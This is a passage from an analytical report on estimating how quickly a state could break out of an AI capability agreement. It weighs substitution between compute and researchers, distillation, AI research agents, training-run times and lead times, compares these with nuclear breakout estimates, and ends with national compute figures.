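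Eastland could not count on matching either rate, because the discoveries behind them came from an industry whose compute was growing rapidly. Another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. At 1.5 a year, Eastland would need four years. Its actual rate would depend on how much its many researchers could discover with few chips for experiments, which the outer elasticity in the nested formula describes.

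### Two estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Their method assumes that a company picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do, so σ determines how far the mix shifts when relative prices change:

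ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

A regression finds the line that best fits the observations, and the line's slope is the estimate of σ. Each company has its own constant, so the slope reflects changes within companies over time rather than lasting differences between them.

The slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used much more of it per employee, so compute and labor look like good substitutes.

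However, larger models may require larger experiments, since a method that works in a small model can fail in a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training that year. The regression then has to include training compute, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

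The two versions can disagree completely about the same company. Suppose its staff and wages stay the same while the price of compute falls by 90 percent, and it increases both research and training compute 380-fold. A tenfold change in relative prices has produced a 380-fold change in compute per researcher, so the plain version gives σ = 2.58 (10^2.58 is about 380). But each near-frontier experiment now uses 380 times as much compute, so the company can only run the same number per researcher as before, and each one costs 38 times as much. The experiments version therefore gives σ = 0.

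Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, only the constant would change, but a trend in the ratio would change the estimates. If it had fallen by two thirds in the example above, the two estimates would be 2.1 and 0.3. The fixed ratio is a particular problem for the experiments version because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same throughout the data. The ratio also looks doubtful for OpenAI, because Denain and Wu found that final runs took only about a tenth of its spending on research and development compute, although the two sources may define research differently.

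The headcounts include product and operations staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, plain compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
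| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. But with different compute prices, the plain estimate falls below 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements. This difference affects the invented states' scores. In the nested formula, Eastland scores 0.50 at σ = 2.58, slightly ahead of Southland, but only 0.41 at σ = 0.89 and 0.20 at σ = 0.

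Neither version is convincing. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the plain version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it removed the whole effect. The experiments version fits the history of the field poorly. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If researchers could make no progress without these experiments, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

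Later work has not settled the question. The September 2026 survey by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, lists no estimate other than Whitfill and Wu's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) assumes an elasticity between 0 and 1 for combining research tasks, without trying to measure it.

### How far unlimited researchers could go

The same elasticity is central to a dispute about a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any extra chips. Sceptics think a shortage of compute for experiments would soon stop it. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states the sceptics' argument using the CES formula and then argues against it.

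The sceptics, who include researchers at Epoch AI, had no good estimate for AI research, so they pointed to manufacturing. The economists Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the labour term in the formula shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. If compute stays fixed and progress now runs at a speed of 1, the limit is:

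maximum speed = w^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight on compute, which Forethought sets at 0.5. It rounds ρ to −0.4 for the manufacturing figure, so even an unlimited number of researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. Without the rounding, the limit is five. Forethought gives these limits for other values:

| σ | ρ | Maximum speed with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2 times |
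| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | No limit |

Forethought objects that this stretches the formula much too far. Studies that measure σ usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. Over that range the value of σ hardly matters. Doubling the number of researchers raises output by 38 percent at σ = 0.7 and 41 percent at σ = 1. With unlimited researchers, output can rise at most fivefold at σ = 0.7 but has no limit at σ = 1. Economists use the CES function largely because it is convenient for theoretical work, and nobody has tested it over several orders of magnitude.

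The low limits also look wrong. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. That improvement alone would reach the limit implied by the manufacturing figure. Forethought considers any limit below ten implausible, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the failures early. It concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. This judgement rests partly on conversations with AI researchers, but the manufacturing figure is no better evidence. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which gives Oberfield and Raval's range as 0.5 to 0.7, notes that they studied traditional capital, not AI.

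A breakout forecaster mostly doesn't need to settle this argument. Eastland's coverage of talent is 4.5 times its coverage of running compute, a ratio outside the range of most studies but far from infinite. In the nested formula, Eastland scores 0.38 at σ = 0.7 and 0.42 at σ = 1, so Southland stays ahead whichever side is right.

Estimates of σ tend to be higher over long periods, when firms have had time to adapt, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could adapt in days or weeks. For a state without such systems, the lower, short-run estimates would be the better guide to a breakout attempt lasting a year or less.

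### Laboratories with a tenth of the compute

Some companies already work with far fewer chips than their rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such companies can make up a tenfold gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or learning from the leaders' models. A technique closes the gap only if it helps the company with less compute more than it helps its rival, since an equal gain in efficiency leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

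Epoch AI does not think poorer companies have an advantage in invention. Scarcity pushes them towards efficiency, and DeepSeek has produced several notable algorithms, but testing an algorithm takes compute, and some inventions save more at large scale. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer design, so having more compute may well help a company invent.

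Followers can copy new AI methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4×10^24 FLOP and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4×10^25. But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. The leaders can also copy the follower, especially when it publishes its models. And even if the follower learned a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

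Epoch AI finds the most promise in distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and several orders of magnitude on MATH, a test of competition problems. This gap suggests that a single test is a poor guide to general ability. Broader comparisons show smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only one part of its development.

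Distilled models lose capability as they get smaller. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scores 71.5 percent on GPQA. Its distilled versions score 62.1 percent with 32 billion parameters, 49.1 percent with 7 billion and 33.8 percent with 1.5 billion. A developer also has to do some reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error, because training on a teacher model's outputs cannot fully replace it. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut compute needs several-fold while keeping broad capabilities, but probably not tenfold. A developer that wants only one narrow capability could save much more compute, which matters if an agreement forbids a system because of one dangerous skill.

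A several-fold reduction in compute needs would be enough to transform Eastland's position, since its chip gap is fivefold. If distillation cut the project's compute needs to a third, Eastland's chip coverage and bottleneck score would both rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Eastland would then pass Southland, whose score would stay at 0.5 because it is short of talent and capital.

The record of Chinese companies fits this fairly well. They have not caught up, but the gap between Chinese and American models on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results had not changed much by April 2026. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, had followed the frontier at a roughly constant distance. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between the two countries may be widening. Even a steady lag should concern a forecaster, because a company that never catches the leader can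 keep reaching the leader's earlier results with less compute. A state in breakout only has to reach a fixed target, and may not care whether others reached it first.

### Breaking out without a teacher

The followers kept their lag short partly by learning from models the leaders had already built. A state in breakout might not have that help.

Under an agreement that freezes capabilities at a certain level, the forbidden system could be more capable than any existing model. In that case, the state would have no outputs from such a system to train on, no published method to copy and no proof that the target was reachable. Its scientists would have to do the expensive exploration that followers normally leave to the leaders. The historical lag measures how quickly followers repeat what leaders have already done, so it would underestimate how long this kind of breakout takes.

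A state that wanted to reproduce an existing system would be in a better position. Companies might cut off its access to the strongest models, or might already have restricted them to selected customers, but the state could have collected the models' outputs beforehand. Epoch AI notes that a developer can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and that MiniMax may have obtained as many as 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Files of that size are easy to store and hard for an inspector to find. The state could also keep copies of open-weight models.

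A forecaster therefore has to know whether the target system already exists before using the lag. If the system is new, the leaders' research costs are a better comparison. The lag is more informative for an existing system, though it still reflects years of regular access to new models, conversations between researchers, and staff moving between companies.

### AI systems as research staff

AI systems can also do some of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen,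 2026) reports daily bills of up to $23,000. For comparison, a salary of $350,000 comes to about $1,400 per working day.

An hour of an agent's work is not worth an hour of a researcher's. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
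| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI found that high-level planning was a very small part of agents' work, and that people still set priorities and chose which results to pursue. Agents may be getting better at these choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

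It is less clear how much faster the research as a whole is going. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI had automated some of the work. The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be contributing a great deal to each model without having changed the pace of progress very much. The report is better evidence on speed because it is a formal assessment, while the interview is one executive's description.

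Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount if experiments still have to wait for chips. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Its experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its compute had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much better AI would have to make research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They find that each extra point of capability on Epoch AI's index would have to raise productivity by about 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude, after the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, or about 9 percent a point. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably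 too high, though they expect the effect to grow. As long as it stays below the threshold, a state cannot assume that AI researchers will keep improving algorithms fast enough to make its chip shortage irrelevant.

### Trading chips for researchers

AI labour runs on chips, so it helps a state that is short of people much more than one that is short of compute. Whitfill and Wu's model makes the connection explicit:

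total research labour = human researchers + (algorithm quality × compute used to run AI researchers) / compute needed per AI researcher

A state with spare chips can use some of them to run AI researchers. Human researchers can find algorithms that reduce the computation needed, but they can't do the rest of it themselves. It would take nearly 2,000 trillion people, each doing one calculation per second, to match a single H100.

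Running AI researchers would take a lot of chips, the input Eastland lacks. Suppose the project needs a thousand researchers, so Eastland has 900. At $2 per H100-hour, an H100 costs $48 a day, so $600 of AI a day corresponds to 12.5 H100s. Giving every researcher that much help would use about 11,000 of Eastland's 20,000 chips. Giving each of them $7,000 of AI a day would take 131,000. These numbers are too high to the extent that OpenAI's prices include a profit margin, but they show the rough scale of the problem.

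A fourth invented state, Westland, has Eastland's values swapped, with running compute of 0.9 and talent of 0.2. The CES formula with equal weights gives both states the same score. Their scores differ once each state can use part of its compute to run AI researchers. The table gives their best scores for two exchange rates between compute and talent.

| Talent gained for 0.1 of compute | Westland, bottleneck | Eastland, bottleneck | Westland, σ = 1 | Eastland, σ = 1 |
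|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 1.45 | 0.46 |

In the middle row, Westland moves 0.35 of its compute into AI research and ends up with 0.55 of each input. At that rate, 100 H100s replace one researcher and cost about $4,800 a day. In the bottom row, AI researchers are ten times as efficient, so Westland could finish ahead of schedule at σ = 1, while Eastland gains only 0.04.

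The bottleneck model should therefore treat the two shortages differently. It can still apply the minimum to running compute, but before applying it to talent, the forecaster should add the research work that the state's spare compute could do. Otherwise, Westland's talent score of 0.2 will make the state look much further from breakout than it is.

The weighted index errs in the opposite direction. With equal weights on compute and talent, it gives both states 0.55. That is right for Westland at the exchange rate in the middle row, because Westland can trade compute for talent. Eastland gets the same score even though it cannot trade talent for compute. No choice of weights fixes this, because a weight sets one exchange rate and applies it in both directions.

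Westland's advantage depends on having a model good enough to do the research, which it would have to own, download before the breakout or steal. It also depends on having enough experienced people to direct the agents, since the evidence from OpenAI comes from a company with one of the strongest research teams in the world. A forecaster could set a minimum for human talent, like the minimum for running compute, though nobody has measured what it should be.

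Compute is also much quicker to reassign than people. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within the affected training work, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. A government that took over a company's chips could switch them from serving customers to running AI researchers at a similar speed, whereas recruiting and training a new team of engineers would take much longer.

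### From one company to a whole country

All the evidence on σ in AI research comes from companies, while a breakout estimate usually starts from national totals. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) warns that a whole economy's elasticity between capital and labour may differ substantially from a firm's. For example, the town with two kinds of bakery could substitute more easily than either bakery alone.

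National totals can also hide a mismatch between chips and researchers. Suppose Eastland's are split between two laboratories, one with 18,000 chips and 100 researchers and the other with 2,000 chips and 800 researchers. At σ = 1, each laboratory scores 0.13, for a total of 0.26 if their findings add up perfectly. If they pooled their chips and researchers, they would score 0.42. A forecaster who used only the national totals would therefore overstate the separate laboratories' combined score by about 60 percent. A government could force the laboratories to merge, but merging would take up part of the breakout period.

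The companies that Whitfill and Wu studied were also growing and could buy compute at market prices, so their spending shows how a company responds when compute gets cheaper. A state that has only a fifth of the chips it needs, and cannot buy more at any price, might find substitution harder than even an accurate estimate for those companies would suggest. The company-level σ is still the more relevant one for a single breakout project, provided the forecaster applies it only to the chips and researchers that the state could bring together.

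## How each model turns inputs into months

Inspectors need to know how many months they have, so a score such as 0.2 or 0.70 must be converted into time. The bottleneck model is the easiest to convert, because dividing the compute a project needs by the rate at which a state can supply it gives a time. A weighted index needs an extra assumption, either about how quickly a state can trade one input for another or about how long past projects took at each score.

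### The length of the run

The basic calculation is:

run time = total compute ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the number of calculations a chip can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Consider a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of the one that produced GPT-6 Astra. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly half its 8-bit rate. With 100,000 H100-equivalents and 40 percent utilisation, the run takes:

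10^27 ÷ (10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

The formula gives about 357 days for 81,000 H100-equivalents, the nominal capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. It doesn't include electricity, so spare power doesn't change either figure once all the chips are running.

Utilisation can change the estimate by months. Grok 4's training run used half as much compute and took an estimated 246 million H100-hours. At the same utilisation, 100,000 chips would finish the larger run in about 205 days instead of 290.

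The choice of target matters far more. The same 100,000 chips would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Experiments also use compute, and if they used as much as the 290-day training run, the project would take 580 days.

Suppose the three invented states all attempt the 10^27 run, which is planned to take 290 days on 100,000 chips. Dividing the planned time by the bottleneck score gives 482 days for Northland, which can power only 60,000 chips, 579 days for Southland, and 1,447 days (almost four years) for Eastland. This division works for chips and power, which set the speed of the run, but not for money, which doesn't affect it.

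A four-year training run is too long to be sensible. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are a mistake for commercial developers, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms. The best length depends on how fast these improve. If each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar, a fixed budget buys 4.05 times as much effective training each year, and the best length is 1/ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months. The rates are uncertain, so Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

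Eastland may be unable to buy better chips during a breakout, but it could improve its algorithms before starting the run. If the algorithms became three times as efficient each year, its fastest plan would be 16 months of research followed by an 11-month run, for a total of 27 months, compared with 48 if it started the run at once. If they became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, the fastest plan would take 44 months. The simple division therefore overstates the time for a state with few chips, and the better its researchers are, the larger the overstatement.

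### Waiting for what is missing

A state may also have to wait for chips, buildings or power. Epoch AI estimates these lead times for commercial developers:

| What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Rented chips | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | About 6 months |
| A data centre | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
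| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. A government could beat some of these times, as xAI did in Memphis, and Epoch AI thinks enough money and political will could speed up other projects. But the two shortest lead times in the table apply only if someone will still rent or sell chips to the state.

When a state gathers its inputs in parallel, the slowest one determines when training can start. Suppose it orders chips that take 6 months, a data centre that takes 12 and a power plant that takes 24, all on the same day. It can start training after 24 months, even if the chips arrive three months early.

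When one step has to follow another, their times add up. A state that has to make its own chips might need 48 months to build a factory, 6 to produce the chips and 9.5 to train the model, for a total of 63.5. Saving a month on any step shortens the total by a month, so a fast step can make up for a slow one, as in a weighted sum, whereas parallel work behaves like a bottleneck model.

Modelers can easily mistake sequential steps for parallel ones, which makes their estimates too short. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, describes an example from *Swords from Plowshares*, a 1977 study led by Albert Wohlstetter. Wohlstetter's team estimated that a state with bomb material could finish the remaining work within a year if it worked in parallel on turning the material into metal, designing and building a weapon, and preparing a test. A state with only a reactor would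 also need a plant to extract plutonium, which would take four years to build. The team put the total at four years, assuming the weapon work could go on during construction. Sagan points out that a state can't make plutonium metal before the plant is running. If all the weapon work had to wait for the plant, the total would be five years. The real figure is probably between the two, since designers can start early.

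*Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon* (Harney, Brown and colleagues, 2006) models the project as a network of tasks. According to Sagan, it lists 196 tasks and estimates that six uranium weapons would take 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 weeks, or 23 percent less, in a crash programme. A government can speed up the project only by giving more resources to its critical tasks, the ones whose delay would hold up the whole project.

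A state can start training an AI before all its inputs arrive, which is an advantage over this kind of construction. Epoch AI believes developers can add chips mid-run, though it takes engineering effort. Northland could therefore start with the 60,000 chips it can power and order a turbine for the rest. If the turbine took 18 months, it would arrive after the run had finished. If it took 12, the run would speed up for its last few weeks and finish on day 443 instead of day 482. If Northland had installed the turbine before the breakout, the run would take about 320 days.

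### Time in a weighted index and a CES score

Dividing the planned 290 days by Eastland's weighted score of 0.70 gives 413 days, less than a third of the bottleneck figure. That estimate is correct only if Eastland has already traded its surpluses for chips and starts with 0.7 of the required amount of every input.

To get a realistic number of months, the forecaster has to include the time the trades take. If Eastland's extra 50,000 chips arrive six months after the breakout, it can train on 20,000 chips until then and 70,000 afterwards, and finishes after 544 days. If they take two years to arrive, it finishes after 935 days.

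A state with more time can therefore substitute for more of the inputs it lacks. A forecaster estimating whether Eastland can finish within a year should use an elasticity of substitution close to zero, while a five-year forecast would justify a higher one.

Converting a CES score into months instead requires deciding which part of the project the score applies to. Good researchers can shorten the preparation, but the speed of the final run depends on running compute. Suppose the preparation would also take 290 days for a state with full coverage, and that running compute and talent have equal weights and an elasticity of 1. Eastland's score for research is 0.42, so its preparation takes 682 days, but its final run still takes 1,447 days.

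The table gives the time for preparation and run together, in months:

| State | Bottleneck model | CES for preparation, bottleneck for the run | Weighted index, with all trades already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | 32 | 30 | 24 |
| Southland | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Eastland | 95 | 70 | 27 |

Eastland's researchers save it 25 months in the second column. The table assumes they find only the methods the plan already relies on. Better methods would also shorten the run.

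### A pause with a two- to three-year breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would use breakout time to set the terms of an AI pause. Governments would first define dangerous capabilities, such as improving itself without human help or enabling biological weapons attacks. They would then permit an AI model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach those capabilities.

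The proposal aims for three years to leave a margin for error. Its author wants at least one real year to respond, and aiming for only one might yield four months. The author also thinks that self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, so existing models may already break the rule, and therefore suggests destroying the weights of some of them, including GPT-6.

The run-time formula gives an idea of how strict a limit on chips might have to be. If the forbidden system needed a run of 10^27 FLOP and nothing else took any time, a state could have about 40,000 H100-equivalents if breakout had to take at least two years, or about 26,000 if it had to take at least three. OpenAI alone had an estimated 1.7 million in 2025, enough to finish the run in 17 days if all of them were used for it.

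Better algorithms would weaken even the stricter limit. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a state with 26,000 chips could finish in two years instead of three. The proposal assumes that a pause would ban research on algorithmic efficiency, and it would tighten the limits if someone leaked a new method.

The proposal also suggests that a weaker starting model could offset a larger stock of chips. A pause that permits GPT-6 and a certain number of chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits only Fable 5.0, an earlier model from Anthropic, and twice as many chips. The proposal gives no formula for this, but the simplest one that fits is:

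breakout time = remaining work ÷ chips

If Fable 5.0 leaves twice as much work to do as GPT-6, a state starting with Fable 5.0 needs twice as many chips to finish in the same time as a state starting with GPT-6. This assumes that models and chips substitute for each other in proportion, as in a Cobb-Douglas function. A state with 50,000 chips would then need 50,000 more to make up for starting with the weaker model, and a state with 500,000 would need 500,000 more. In a weighted index, the stronger model would be worth the same number of chips to both states. In a bottleneck model, starting with the weaker model would not slow down a state whose pace was limited by its chips.

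However, doubling the chips may not halve the time. If the remaining work were research that depended equally on running compute and talent, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, twice the chips would make it only 41 percent faster. Breakout would then take longer from the pause with the weaker model.

The factor of two could also change along the way. According to the proposal, progress speeds up near the danger level because stronger models help build their successors. Going from 80 to 100 percent of the way would then take less time than going from 60 to 80, so starting at 60 percent instead of 80 would more than double the remaining time and could offset having more than twice as many chips.

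### Counting centrifuges

Like the run-time formula, estimates of Iran's breakout time divide the remaining work by the rate at which Iran's centrifuges can do it. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* measures this work in separative work units (SWU), a measure of the effort needed to separate one form of uranium from another. Iran's first-generation centrifuges each do about one SWU a year.

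One bomb takes about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment, which contains the standard 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235. For a set of centrifuges that does 6,000 SWU a year, the Washington Institute's figures give these times:

| Starting material | SWU per kilogram of product | SWU for one bomb | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 170.42 | 4,730 | 9.5 months |
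| Uranium at 3.67 percent | 63.29 | 1,760 | 3.5 months |
| Uranium at 19.75 percent | 17.70 | 490 | 1 month |

The 5,060 first-generation centrifuges that the 2015 deal allowed would have needed about 11 months starting from natural uranium, close to the deal's one-year target. Iran's small permitted stockpile would have shortened that time a little.

Enriched uranium counts as work already done, much like the starting model in the pause proposal. But a stronger AI model may also speed up the remaining research, whereas a stock of uranium doesn't speed up the centrifuges.

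While inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and weigh its uranium, analysts could keep their breakout estimates within a fairly narrow range. For late February 2020, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* gave 3.8 months, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. The Arms Control Association attributes the wider range of three to six months that June to uncertainty about how well Iran's advanced centrifuges worked and about the mix of enrichment levels in its stockpile.

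Later estimates differed because they used different end points. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, argued that Iran already had enough uranium at 60 percent to make a nuclear explosive. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) put the time needed to produce 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium at about one week, although Iran had added centrifuges since 2022. Estimates are longer still when the end point is a finished bomb. The Arms Control Association cites a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build the weapon.

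These calculations estimated only how soon Iran could have enough material for a bomb if it tried. Nobody knows how accurate they were, because Iran never tried. They assumed that every centrifuge worked perfectly, so they probably gave something close to the shortest possible time. They couldn't predict whether Iran would decide to build a bomb, and it spent about three years within weeks of having enough material without building one.

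The calculation also depends on inspectors' access to nuclear sites. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, or enter an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared that year. Analysts can still use the formula without this access, but they can no longer check its inputs.

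### Scores of nuclear capacity

Political scientists have also measured nuclear capacity with scores built from national statistics, much like the AI indices. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, cover 192 countries up to 2002. They give a country one point for each of these seven things:

- known uranium deposits, or uranium it has already produced
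- steel or aluminium production
- nitric or sulphuric acid production
- nitrogen fertiliser production
- factories that make or assemble vehicles, together with radio or television production
- more than three years of experience with a nuclear reactor
- at least 200 megawatts of electricity capacity, or an equivalent level of production

Some of these items stand in for skills. The vehicle and radio factories, for example, represent expertise in explosives and electronics. Jo and Gartzke score each item as yes or no because they saw no clear way to decide how much of it a weapons programme needs.

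They built the score, which does not measure time, to help explain why states start nuclear weapons programmes and acquire weapons. It had some success, and Sagan reports that they found a strong link between a high score and starting a programme.

The score is a poor guide to which states are close to a bomb. Sagan points out that in 2001 it put Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea, which had already separated plutonium and would test a weapon five years later. Trinidad had neither uranium nor reactor experience but earned the other five points, while North Korea earned only four. Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all had the full seven points, but South Africa did not, although it had built six weapons in the 1980s and still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

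Adding the points let Trinidad's factories make up for its lack of uranium. Taking the minimum would also have been misleading, because North Korea lacked three of the seven items and would have scored zero. Richard Stoll's earlier index treated every indicator as necessary, and it rated North Korea incapable of building a weapon in 1992, after the country had removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor.

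Both indices left out the ability to make highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is the hardest part of building a bomb. A bottleneck model can be badly wrong if its list of necessary inputs is wrong. Sagan argues that such indices measure how self-sufficient a weapons programme could be rather than how quickly a state could finish one. North Korea could score badly on industry and still be close to a bomb because it had plutonium.

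Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, try to improve on the simple sum. They object that earlier measures treat every indicator as equally informative and ignore measurement error. They use item response theory, a method from exam analysis, where some questions reveal more about a student's ability than others. It uses the pattern of results across countries to estimate each country's nuclear proficiency and how uncertain that estimate is. They find that their estimates fit what researchers already know about nuclear proficiency and make finer distinctions than older measures. The weights are estimated rather than chosen by researchers, but the resulting proficiency score is still not measured in units of time.

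A forecaster could try to turn either kind of score into months by comparing it with how long past nuclear weapons programmes took. Jo and Gartzke's data give the start date and first-weapon date for nine successful programmes. These programmes took between 3 years (the United States) and 16 years (India), with a median of 8.

Capacity explains only part of that range. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, two years after restarting its programme, but then held back. Jo and Gartzke date its weapons to 1988. A state in breakout would presumably move faster, so an estimate based on these programmes could be years too long. A forecaster with a weighted index of AI inputs has even less evidence to work from, because no state has yet broken out of an AI agreement.

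## How the choice changes the ranking of countries

The United States ranks first and China second under all four formulas compared below. India ranks third of the six countries under two of the formulas and last under the other two, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) moves in the opposite direction.

### Figures for six countries

| Country | AI compute, 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Electricity per year (terawatt-hours) | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Evidence on investment |
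|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12,300,000 | 4,520 | 220,520 | Over $300 billion in 2025 |
| China | 1,700,000 | 10,580 | About 197,000 | Nearly $100 billion in 2025 |
| India | 42,000 | About 2,000 | 50,460 | 1-gigawatt site planned |
| France | 117,000 | About 550 | 18,820 | 1-gigawatt site planned |
| South Korea | 65,000 | About 600 | 5,960 | Site costing up to $35 billion planned |
| UAE | 395,000 | About 170 | 3,090 | 5-gigawatt campus planned |

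The American and Chinese compute figures combine two sources. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Multiplying the total by these shares gives 12.3 million for the United States and 1.7 million for China. The Chinese figure is fairly consistent with a separate Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

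The other four compute figures are much rougher. TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) puts South Korea at 5.1 million H100-equivalents, France at 2.4 million and India at 1.2 million, all far above China's 400,000. These totals seem to come from Epoch AI's list of chip clusters, which includes sites not yet built. A single site planned for 2028 makes up nearly all of South Korea's total. The figures in the table are the exact totals, as reproduced in Mr Branding's *United States Anchors the Field* (2025), minus the largest planned sites.

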